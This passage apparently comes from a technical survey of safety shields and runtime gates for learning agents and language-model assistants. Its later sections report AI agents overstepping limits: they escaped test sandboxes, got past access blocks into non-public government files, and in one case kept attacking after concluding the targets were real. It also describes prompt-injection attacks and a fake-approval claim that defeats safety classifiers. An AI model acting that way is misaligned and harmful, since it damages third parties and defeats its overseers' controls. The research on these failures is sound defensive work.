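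The six-level tank, whose winning region is empty, shows why. An adversary can force a violation within nine steps from any state, whatever the controller does. If each possible change in level is equally likely, and there are at most three per step, random changes match the adversary's moves with a probability of at least (1/3)⁹, or 1 in 19,683. The same is true of every later block of nine steps, so the tank eventually overflows or runs dry with probability 1.

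In any finite model, a violation that an adversary can force takes finitely many steps, each with a positive probability. The controller can therefore be safe with probability 1 from exactly the states in the winning region, and learning the probabilities does not enlarge that region. Alshiekh and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that their shields block only the actions they must. For every action that a shield blocks, there is a random environment consistent with the model in which that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

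This standard is sometimes too strict, as it was for the boxed-in car. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead permit some risk. For each action a, they compute the probability r(a) of a violation if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. Write r* for the lowest of these probabilities in the current state. The shield permits a if

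δ · r(a) ≤ r*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If δ is 1, the agent may take only the safest actions, and if δ is 0, it may take any. If δ is 0.5 and the safest action carries a risk of 1%, the agent may take actions with a risk of up to 2%.

They tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They estimated the ghosts' habits by watching them in small mazes, and the shield looked ten steps ahead. The table shows the share of games that the agent won during 300 games of training:

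| Maze | Ghosts | Won without a shield | Won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340 but never led to a win. Jansen and colleagues explain that three or four ghosts can surround the player and that a shield with a ten-step horizon cannot prevent this for long enough.

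### How small risks add up

If every step carries an independent risk p, the probability of at least one violation in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step gives a total risk of about 1% over 100 steps, 9.5% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. A system that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. To keep the total risk below 1% over that time, the risk per step would have to be about 1 in a million.

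A shield that judges each action separately can let the total risk exceed the owner's limit. Suppose a robot's route ends with an unavoidable 10% risk of an accident, and two optional shortcuts along the way each carry a further 10% risk. The owner accepts a total risk of 20%. With one shortcut the total is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and with both it is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. Jansen and colleagues' rule with δ = 0.5 permits both, because each shortcut, when the robot reaches it, raises the remaining risk from 10% to only 19%. The example is adapted from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), which points out that standard probabilistic shields do not limit the total risk.

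A short look-ahead causes a similar problem. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but is dangerous. The shield is meant to permit an action only if the risk over a fixed number of steps is at most 5%. When the shield's look-ahead was 75 steps or fewer, the agent learned to take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of its journeys were unsafe, compared with none when the look-ahead was at least 100 steps.

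### No best shield once some risk is allowed

The water tank has a single maximally permissive controller. Heck and colleagues prove with a five-state example that such a controller need not exist when safety is probabilistic. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to either the kitchen or the workshop. In each room it can act carefully, which is safe, or recklessly, which always causes an accident. The accepted risk of an accident is 50%.

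A robot that is reckless only in the kitchen meets this limit, and so does one that is reckless only in the workshop. A robot that is reckless in both always has an accident. When a robot is reckless in the kitchen, the shield can't determine what the robot would have done in the workshop. The shield is therefore unsafe if it permits recklessness in both rooms, but if it forbids recklessness in either room, it interferes with a robot that meets the limit.

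A limit on probability applies to all the possible runs together, unlike the policies that Schneider's monitors can enforce. The shield therefore has to divide the accepted risk among the runs in advance.

Heck and colleagues build such shields gradually, starting with one that permits only the safest actions. After each episode (one attempt at the task), the program reviews the choices the agent tried to make and permits a choice if the total risk would stay within the limit even under the riskiest behavior the shield allows. The program must wait until the episode ends. If it could add choices immediately, it would permit risky behavior in the kitchen or the workshop whenever the robot was there, so every robot could take risks in both.

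The table compares shields for an agent that pursues reward and ignores safety. The accepted risk is 20%. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Managing a device's power | Drone delivery, 1,859 states | Drone delivery, 87,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9%, all | 24.0%, all | 91.2%, all |
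| Strict | 0%, 77% | 0%, 21% | 0%, 16% |
| Fixed margin | 47.9%, all | 24.0%, all | 13.9%, 92% |
| Built gradually | 6.2%, 87% | 16.0%, 54% | 19.7%, 73% |

The fixed-margin shield permits any action that is at most a set amount riskier than the safest one. It had no effect in two of the problems. In the third, it did better than the gradual shield on both measures, but without a guarantee. Jansen and colleagues' original rule limits an action's risk to a multiple of the lowest risk available. All three problems offer a course of action without any risk, so that limit was zero and the rule behaved like the strict shield.

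The extra bookkeeping is manageable. The gradual shield checked at least 700 actions per second and added less than 500 megabytes of memory, but it requires the exact probability of every transition.

### Learning the probabilities

Brorholt and colleagues drop that requirement. Their shield starts with a list of the possible transitions and estimates their probabilities while the agent trains. Each estimate is a range that narrows as data accumulates. Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and permits it.

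An action that the cautious shield blocks produces no data, so the agent may never discover that the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent bypass the shield in 5% of steps and pick any action at random. This helps the agent learn, but the shield can no longer guarantee safety during training.

In one of the five test problems, an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. After training without a shield, it fell in during 99.2% of episodes. A shield with the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, and one with learned probabilities to 4.0%. The average reward was 30.4 without a shield and 19.9 with the true probabilities. With the learned probabilities it was 8.3, less than half the reward with the true ones.

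In a simplified aircraft problem, the learned shield left a risk of 8.3%, although its limit was 5%. The limit is not a guarantee, because when no action meets it, the shield permits the actions closest in risk to the safest one. Brorholt and colleagues also found that the agent's first, imperfect route looked safer than routes the agent had hardly tried, because it had the most data. The shield then kept the agent on that route. The method assumes that the environment does not change. If the other aircraft began to fly differently, the old data would make the shield's risk estimates inaccurate.

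Information about the current state may also arrive late. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, designed shields that tolerate such delays and tested shields in driving simulators. In the nine-level tank example, a controller that knows the starting state can keep the tank safe with a gauge that is two steps late, by opening the valve at a reading of 3 or less and closing it at 4 or more. It can't do so with a gauge that is three steps late, because if the valve has been closed for three steps and the gauge shows 4, the level could be anything from 1 to 4. No move is then certain to be safe, as with the light that came on at level 5.

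### Where the safety model comes from

The main criticism of shielding is that someone has to supply a correct model before the agent starts, while reinforcement learning is most useful where nobody has one. Alshiekh and colleagues agree that this is the main drawback but argue that the need for a model is unavoidable, because if an action's safety depends on the state, nobody can tell which actions are safe without at least a rough model of that dependence.

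They reply that the model can leave out most of the task. The shield for the hot water tank came from a game with 602 states that leaves out energy, which the agent has to learn about. The reduction is much larger in Pac-Man. A full model has to record which dots remain, and each dot doubles the number of states. The ghosts are equally dangerous whether or not the dots are there, so the safety model ignores the dots. For one maze, this reduced the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². Jansen and colleagues could then compute the shield in pieces, since only the states within ten steps matter for each decision.

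This answers the objection about effort better than the one about correctness. A small model is easier to check, but one missing transition can still invalidate the guarantee. A probabilistic shield, unlike a strict one, also needs accurate probabilities. In Pac-Man, those came from watching ghosts in other mazes.

The shield also needs the system's current state in the model. In *Seaquest*, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable instruments to measure all three.

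## An email and payments assistant: rules that need judgement

Instruments can measure a submarine's depth and oxygen, but an assistant that handles someone's email and payments also has to obey rules about things that no instrument measures, such as whether a message contains personal data. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint, studies a language-model assistant with three rules:

- It never emails personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
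- It never transfers more than a set amount to the same recipient in one day.
- After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing more.

Nobody can unsend an email, so a *gate* checks every tool call before it takes effect and either allows or blocks it. Like the controller in front of the release agent, a gate is a shield for an agent that acts through software tools.

### Two rules that a gate can enforce exactly

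To enforce the daily cap, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day. Write s for the total so far, v for the amount of a proposed transfer and c for the cap. The gate blocks the transfer if

s + v > c,

and otherwise allows it and adds v to s. With a cap of $500, it allows a transfer of $300, blocks a second one of $250 and then allows one of $200. A new day starts a new total. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied it could get a fresh allowance by naming another day. The revocation rule needs only a yes-or-no entry that records whether the user has revoked access.

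Ray requires a gate to be *sound*, meaning that the actions it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. The gate must also be *transparent*, meaning that it never interferes with an agent whose proposals all comply. Ray proves that a gate can be both if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise the permitted histories, those that contain no violation so far. The cap and the revocation rule meet both conditions.

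One direction of the proof is simple, because a gate that recognises permitted histories can block exactly the actions that would make a permitted history forbidden. The rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, which is a liveness property, illustrates the other direction. When the agent proposes a payment, a transparent gate has to allow it, since a confirmation may follow. If none ever does, the agent has broken the rule and the gate cannot take the payment back. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce this rule, but a gate has to decide at once. Ray also shows that a gate cannot enforce more rules by replacing actions or deciding at random.

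Like Schneider's monitors, the gate only has to look one step ahead, because blocking an action is always safe in Ray's model.

### Rules that never forbid anything

Before using a long list of rules, a company may want to check whether they ever forbid anything, since a rule set that never does probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this in general if the rule language has two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero, because such rules can simulate the two-counter machines of the halting argument. The gate can still enforce these rules, since it only has to update the counters as actions happen.

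The question becomes decidable in a more restricted language. Its counters can only rise, the rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and one recipient's counters never affect another's. The problem is then in PSPACE, which means that an algorithm can solve it with an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules. Two simplifications make this possible:

- Under a cap of $500, all totals above $500 are equivalent. If amounts are in whole dollars, the algorithm needs only 502 values: 0 to 500, and "more than 500".
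- Some recipient can exceed the cap if and only if a single recipient considered alone can, so the algorithm tracks only one.

The restricted language can still express daily caps, quotas, revocation and a requirement to log in before access. But it would lose its advantage if rules could compare two counters. One counter could then record increases and the other decreases, so their difference would behave like a counter that rises and falls.

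### Does this email contain personal data?

If the gate could identify personal data without error, the first rule would be as easy to enforce as the other two, because every violation ends with an email that the gate could have blocked. In practice, the gate relies on a classifier, often another language model, which reads the proposed action and gives it a risk score. The gate blocks actions that score at or above a threshold.

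The score is an observation in the same sense as Ana's view of the opaque cups. If two emails get the same score and only one contains personal data, the gate cannot treat them differently. To rule out violations, it would have to block every email with a score that a violating email might get. If a violating email might get any of the possible scores, the gate would have to block all emails.

A gate that accepts some risk can make two kinds of error. A *miss* lets a violation through, and a *false block* stops a legitimate action. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but causes more false blocks. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, identifies the best possible trade-off. It uses a ratio for each score, which is the fraction of violations that receive the score divided by the fraction of legitimate actions that do. A gate that blocks the scores with the highest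 ratios has the fewest false blocks for its rate of misses, so improving on it requires better information.

Ray measured how much it helps a classifier to see where a request came from, and found that this depended on the classifier. The test used 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. Each call appeared in two versions with identical wording. In one, the user had asked for the action, and in the other, the request came from text that a tool had returned. A classifier that sees only the call cannot tell the two versions apart. When the classifiers also saw the source of the request, one with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 of the 123 pairs. One with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest.

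### Choosing a threshold

*Conformal calibration* is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps misses below a target rate δ. The designer collects n examples of violations, lets the classifier score them, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1)δ, rounded down.

If k is 0, the gate blocks everything. The expected miss rate is at most δ for any distribution of scores, as long as future violations resemble the examples.

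This method needs many example violations. With a target of 5%, k is 0 if there are fewer than 19. Ray tried the method on 132 AgentDojo instructions, of which 35 were violations, using half of the instructions at a time to set the threshold. Each half contained too few violations, so with a 5% target the gate blocked everything for all 23 classifiers. With a 10% target, k was 1 and the threshold was the lowest score of any example violation. At that threshold, the gate using Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of legitimate requests.

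Longer tasks make this harder because the assistant has more opportunities to break the rule. To limit the risk to 5% over a task of 20 calls, a designer can require a miss rate of at most 0.25% per call, but this takes at least 399 examples. Calibrating on whole tasks instead of single calls avoids dividing the 5% by 20, but the designer then needs recordings of whole tasks that resemble future ones.

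The guarantee also fails if an attacker changes what violations look like. Ray added a short claim of prior administrator approval to each of the 35 violations. At a fixed threshold, Gemma 2 9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. Eight of the 11 classifiers in this test clearly got worse. Two Claude models missed fewer violations, but with so few examples this may be chance. This attack doesn't affect the cap or the revocation rule, because the gate enforces them without a classifier.

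Catching some violations requires both kinds of check. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and amends the cargo list. The cargo field looks harmless, but a free-text note mentions ammunition. Each call is acceptable by itself, but crossing the line with this cargo would misuse the marking. To refuse the crossing, a gate needs a record of the marking, the aircraft's position and a way to interpret the note. In simulations, attacks succeeded when the gate used only one or two of its three checks (of place, order and text), and none succeeded when it used all three. A check can also return an uncertain result, so that a guess does not count as a definite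 violation.

### What the agent tries next

These error rates describe one call at a time. When the gate refuses a call, a real agent usually tries something else, as the release agent did, so each refusal affects which calls the gate has to judge later.

Ray illustrates this with two assistants that behave identically until a gate intervenes. Each begins by writing an email that has a 10% chance of containing personal data, and the classifier gives all emails the same score. If the first email goes out, neither assistant proposes a violation afterwards. If the gate blocks it, one assistant does something harmless next, but the other writes a new email with the same 10% risk.

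A gate that must prevent every violation has to block the first email from both assistants. It can then let the first assistant continue, but it must also block the second assistant's new email. On average, it blocks 0.9 legitimate emails from the first assistant and 1.8 from the second. Logs recorded without a gate look the same for both, so nobody can work out from those logs and the classifier's scores how well a gate would perform.

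Memory can help the gate, as it helped Ana when she had seen the coin. In another of Ray's examples, the agent's first proposal gets either a high or a low risk score. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which gets the same score whatever the first score was. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time after a high first score and 2% of the time after a low one. If the accepted risk of a violation is 5%, the best gate that remembers the first score blocks 0.55 legitimate proposals on average. The best gate that uses only the current score and whether the proposal is the first or second blocks 0.86, and the best gate with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

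An agent's persistence can also be useful. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, studied an agent that has to repair a simulated power grid with overloaded lines. The grid starts in a bad state, and no single action fixes it. The gate tries each proposal on a copy of the simulator, and the agent may make up to three proposals per step. The table shows how many of 120 runs ended with the grid repaired:

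| The gate admits an action if | Repaired |
|---|---|
| it ends every overload | 0 |
| it raises the total overload by at most 5% | 96 |
| it overloads no new line and makes no overloaded line more than about 5% worse | 120 |

The first gate refuses every possible first step. The second can accept a small improvement that leaves the agent stuck. The third is stricter than the second, and its refusals make the agent keep looking until it finds a better action. The gap between the second and third gates was larger on the three scenarios that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, where all 21 runs were repaired under the third gate and at most 9 under any version of the second.

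### The same tasks with and without a gate

Because ungated logs cannot settle the matter, Ray ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate and then repeated them with two different gates. The agent was a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The strict gate used a classifier with 3 billion parameters and a low threshold, and the lighter gate used one with 7 billion and a higher threshold. The table gives the number of successful attacks for each kind of task:

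| Tasks | Episodes | No gate | Lighter gate | Strict gate | Calls blocked by strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 91% |
| Slack messages | 105 | 25 | 11 | 3 | 60% |
| Travel | 140 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 62% |
| Office work | 560 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| All | 949 | 45 | 30 | 4 | 78% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and the agent completed only 18.0% of tasks, down from 25.4%. Much of the loss came from the office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without the gate. The lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24.3%, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the four groups.

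Much of the strict gate's success may come from blocking so many calls. A gate that blocked the same share of calls in each group at random would let about 14 of the 45 attacks succeed, assuming every attack needed one particular call and the agent never retried. The strict gate let 4 through, so its classifier helped, but by less than the fall from 45 to 4 suggests.

A good result on single calls did not carry over to whole tasks either. Ray tried Gemma 2 9B in the gate at three high thresholds, and none significantly reduced successful attacks in banking or Slack tasks. On banking tasks, the strictest setting blocked 35% of calls but lowered the number of successful attacks only from 12 to 9.

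Ray then repeated the 389 banking, Slack and travel episodes and compared them one by one. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one call sometimes led the agent into a different attack. But some of these cases may be due to chance, because the ungated agent fell for 38 attacks this time and 45 in the same episodes before.

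These figures are a poor guide to the rates to expect from a current frontier agent. Ray notes that the small agent completes fewer tasks than a frontier model and is less likely to carry out an attacker's instructions.

### Looking more than one step ahead

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety for language-model agents. It finds that monitoring agents as they run is the most mature way to enforce safety, but that the guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

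Checking the next step is enough to guarantee that the daily cap and the revocation rule are never broken, but it is not enough when blocking an action can itself be unsafe. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If it is carrying parcels at the other end of the house after nine minutes and fifty seconds, blocking its next action does not prevent the violation, because the passage of time causes it, as with Schneider's time limit in seconds. The controller has to act earlier.

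The stove example comes from *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025). The same team had earlier built AgentSpec, a language for writing safety rules for agents. AgentSpec checks the rules after each decision the model makes and applies them exactly as written, but Wang and Wei point out that it reacts only when a violation is imminent or has already happened. A designer can add a rule that acts earlier, but has to know in advance how early is enough.

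Their newer system, ProbGuard, estimates this from recorded runs. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and estimates how often each situation leads to each of the others. It then calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current situation. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or prompts it to reconsider. ProbGuard assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recordings, whereas Jansen and colleagues' probabilistic shield assumes that it will act as safely as possible.

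Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on a household agent that used GPT-4o mini:

| Response to risk | Threshold | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Reconsider | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Asking the agent to reconsider preserved far more of its usefulness than stopping it, but more runs were unsafe. In a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven scenarios, in one case 38.7 seconds ahead. At the threshold that gave this warning, though, it also raised false alarms in all the tests on safe runs. At a threshold with no false alarms, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.8 seconds ahead, and three of the seven came less than a second before the violation.

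ProbGuard formally guarantees that, with enough recorded runs, its estimate of the probability of staying safe is probably close to the true value. For the household tasks, an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The experiments used 30 per task, so the guarantee does not cover them. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. The runs are recorded before deployment, so they may not show how the agent behaves after a warning. Ray found the same gap in ungated logs.

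*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) again uses a game against an adversary. The system starts from a written manual, such as a company's rules for business trips: check the distance before booking, don't fly less than 500 km, and book business class only for an urgent trip with no economy seats left. A language model translates the manual into temporal logic and constraints on the details of each tool call. MENTOR then builds a finite game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. It marks the calls that would break a rule immediately or make a violation unavoidable later, and also those that bring the task closer to completion.

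If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call and tells the agent to check the distance first. It also stops the agent from finishing while a required booking is missing, unless the agent reaches its call limit. This guidance matters because agents under other guards often kept repeating blocked calls. Gu and Zhu had not measured whether this happens.

Anand and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the agent got it right in all five attempts. With GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR raised the success rate from 62% to 77% on one set of tasks and from 21% to 40% on a set of retail tasks. With Llama 3.1, an older open model, it raised the rate on banking tasks from 0% to 76%. On the first set, the open model Gemma 4 succeeded 51% of the time without a guard, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. Each of these figures has a standard error of 7 points, so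 the difference between the two guards may be due to chance.

MENTOR's game covers the whole task, which is more than the systems in the survey cover. The survey's systematic search ended in May 2026. MENTOR's guarantee applies to the translated rules, however, and nobody has proved that the translation matches the manual. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. MENTOR uses a different formal language and tests its translations on example cases, so its translations may be right more often. While the agent works, another language model converts the task description and some of the tools' replies into facts that the game can use. If that model misreads a reply, the gate applies a correct strategy to a state that doesn't match the real one.

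Looking further ahead might also reduce what the survey calls the *verifier tax*. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most important empirical result they reviewed, but warn that it comes from a single study and needs independent replication.

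## The agent incidents of 2026: when the running system differs from its model

Any controller that works from a model can act on the wrong state, for example when a gate misreads a tool's reply. Gu and Zhu, who designed the controller for the release agent, give four conditions that rule this out. They prove that if all four hold, a controller that is safe on the model also keeps the running system safe.

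### Counting biscuits on a notepad

Suppose Ana and Ben's biscuit jar is opaque, so Ana keeps count on a notepad. She starts from eight and subtracts every biscuit she or Ben takes. Her winning strategy is to leave seven, four or one, and she can follow it using only the number on the notepad.

Ana takes one biscuit and writes on her notepad that seven are left. While nobody is looking, a child takes another, which leaves six. Ben takes two. Ana believes five are left, so she takes one to leave four, but the jar now holds three. Ben takes two more, and Ana has to take the last biscuit because she applied a correct strategy to the wrong count.

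The notepad is the model here, and the jar is the running system. Write x for the real state, m for the state that the controller has recorded, and R for the set of pairs (x, m) in which m describes x correctly. With x₀ and m₀ for the states at the start, Gu and Zhu's conditions are:

- *The start matches.* The pair (x₀, m₀) is in R.
- *Steps match.* If (x, m) is in R and an action or event that the controller records changes the states to x′ and m′, then (x′, m′) is in R. Steps that the controller doesn't record, such as the agent's own reasoning, must leave the real state matching the old m.
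- *Bad states match.* If (x, m) is in R and m is not bad, then x is safe.
- *Nothing bypasses the controller.* The agent's consequential actions take effect only after the controller admits them, and the controller records every outside event.

The proof goes through a run step by step. The record matches reality at the start, and because nothing bypasses the controller, it still matches after every later step. The controller keeps the record out of bad states, so the real system stays out of them too.

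Gu and Zhu also show that none of the conditions can be dropped. In each of these examples, only one requirement fails and the system can become unsafe:

| What fails | Example |
|---|---|
| The start matches | The model starts with an approval that no human gave |
| Steps match | The controller treats the deletion of the live database as the deletion of a test copy |
| Bad states match | The model does not mark a leaked credential as bad |
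| No action bypasses the controller | The agent calls the deployment service directly |
| No event bypasses the controller | An incident freezes releases, but the controller never records it and admits a release |

The aircraft grid had to meet a similar condition, but ACAS X makes a new estimate of the state every second. The release agent's controller only updates its record, so one missed event can leave that record wrong for the rest of the run.

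### Keeping the record true

Designers must include in the model every fact on which safety depends, so that its start and bad states match those of the running system. Whether the steps match depends on the interface that turns the agent's text into actions, which Gu and Zhu consider the part most prone to error. The controller must also handle proposals one at a time. Otherwise, if two agents proposed a rollout at the same moment, it could check both against a single approval before recording either, and admit both.

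An operator can stop the agent from bypassing the controller by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and giving the passwords for its tools only to a trusted intermediary. A sandbox can't ensure that the controller detects outside events. The controller receives tool results and human approvals because they pass through it, but it has no record of an outside incident unless the source reports it.

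If the controller receives a report of an event that the model does not allow at that point, it stops admitting actions and calls a human. An unreported event can't trigger this stop. Neither can an incident that someone reports late, because the model still allows it. Gu and Zhu therefore suggest that the controller check whether a freeze is in force before it admits a release.

### Tests that were not sealed off

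In 2026 several AI agents reached computer systems they were not supposed to reach. Relating these incidents to Gu and Zhu's conditions requires interpretation, because the companies involved did not describe their systems in these terms. None of the accounts mentions a synthesised controller, so the incidents test only the theorem's premises.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed the three best-documented incidents on 30 July. It measures its models' hacking abilities with exercises against fictional targets, and it believed these exercises had no internet access. But in some exercises it ran with Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, a misconfiguration had left a connection open without either company knowing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained access to the real systems of three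 organisations.

If every machine in an exercise is fictional, breaking into one harms nobody. A model of the system built on that assumption has no bad states, so its winning region contains every state and no controller is needed. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models, to measure what the models could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. But the connection was open, so actions that no controller had approved took effect in the real world.

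One exercise also suggests how the running system's steps can fail to match those in its model. The exercise's fictional company had the same name as a real website, so an action against the exercise's target could also be an action against a real company.

The false belief lasted for months. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July, the day after it began to review its records. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. The incidents occurred in only 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, so someone who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them. Testing the internet connection directly would have been far easier, and Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

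The models had the same false information, because their instructions said that they had no internet access. They responded differently when evidence to the contrary appeared:

- Claude Opus 4.7 concluded in all four of its runs that the systems were real, but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
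- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic sees a possible improvement in its latest model but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The incidents do show that an operator cannot count on the agent to notice that the model of its environment is wrong.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The open connection and the false instructions support this view, but Opus 4.7's decision to carry on counts against it. Anthropic is also judging its own conduct. In July it said it was discussing an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had access to its systems comparable to its own risk assessors' access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access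 to its models*, METR may publish its findings on risks and incidents without prior approval, apart from limited redactions.

### A wall with an unknown flaw

Anthropic began its review because of a disclosure by OpenAI on 21 July. OpenAI had believed that one of its test environments was isolated, but its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

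As in Anthropic's case, the agents' actions bypassed any control over what they did outside the test, but for a different reason. Anthropic could have found the open connection by checking for it. OpenAI's environment did have a barrier, so a faithful model would have had to include the possibility that the agents could break through it. An embedded controller faces this difficulty because its own machinery is part of the world it has to model.

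In another incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks and into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. Australian officials said it accessed public and non-public files and also wrote files, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database. The case became public in September. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* adds that the model was in training at the time and had bypassed safeguards.

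These accounts are brief and second-hand, so it is harder to say which condition failed. If OpenAI assumed that a research task would only read public pages, then its model did not include writing files on a government system. The access blocks, whoever set them up, did not cover every route to the files.

### World model, specification, verifier

In the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, safety depended on an assumption about the environment that turned out to be false. One proposal would make such assumptions an explicit part of every safety claim. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues define a *guaranteed safe* AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee:

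- A *world model* describes how the AI system's environment behaves and responds to the system.
- A *safety specification* states what the system has to satisfy.
- A *verifier* establishes that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

In the water tank example, the world model lists the possible changes in level, the specification requires the level to stay between 1 and 9, and the verifier is the argument that the controller never leaves the winning region. For other systems, the guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm.

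Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification. They also want it to over-approximate these effects where feasible, as the safe version of the aircraft grid does. These conditions serve the same purpose as Gu and Zhu's requirements that steps match and nothing bypasses the controller.

### Can anyone model the world?

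Critics object that no adequate model of the physical and social world exists. They argue that physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about a system acting in the real world. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that some proposals would need quantum chemistry and something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since much of human RNA is still unexplained.

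Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system. This is a good answer for some specifications, such as the rule against releasing software during a freeze, which needs no biology. But a rule that an AI system must never help design a harmful organism needs a great deal of biology, because nobody can say which designs are harmful without it.

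Leaving facts out of the model of a system is also risky. The exercises at Anthropic were far simpler than the physical world, and one missing fact, an open internet connection, was enough to make the model wrong. Over-approximation protects against this kind of omission, but it can leave the controller without a winning strategy.

The nine-level tank illustrates this trade-off. Suppose that an open valve raises the level by at most 2 in 999 steps out of 1,000, but by 3 in the other. A controller that relies on the old model may open the valve at level 3, and the level may then rise to 5, 7 and 10, so the tank overflows. If the model instead allows a rise of 3 in every step, it is faithful but its winning region is empty, because even opening the valve at level 1 may take the level to 4, 7 and 10. If someone can show that a rise of 3 happens at most once in any three steps, the controller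 can keep the tank safe by opening the valve only at level 1 or 2. A useful guarantee may therefore require more knowledge of the world, and the critics doubt that anyone can obtain enough of it outside simple systems.

Another reply is that AI systems could learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent refine a predictive model as it acts and build a simpler symbolic model that a verifier can analyse. It cites research in which the error of learned models could be measured. This would help if the error had a known upper limit, which a designer could allow for. A low average error is not enough, as in the example of the tank whose model is right in 999 steps out of 1,000. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. Errors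 can also come from the observations, the system's memory, its choice of plan or how it carries out the plan, and later updates can preserve them.

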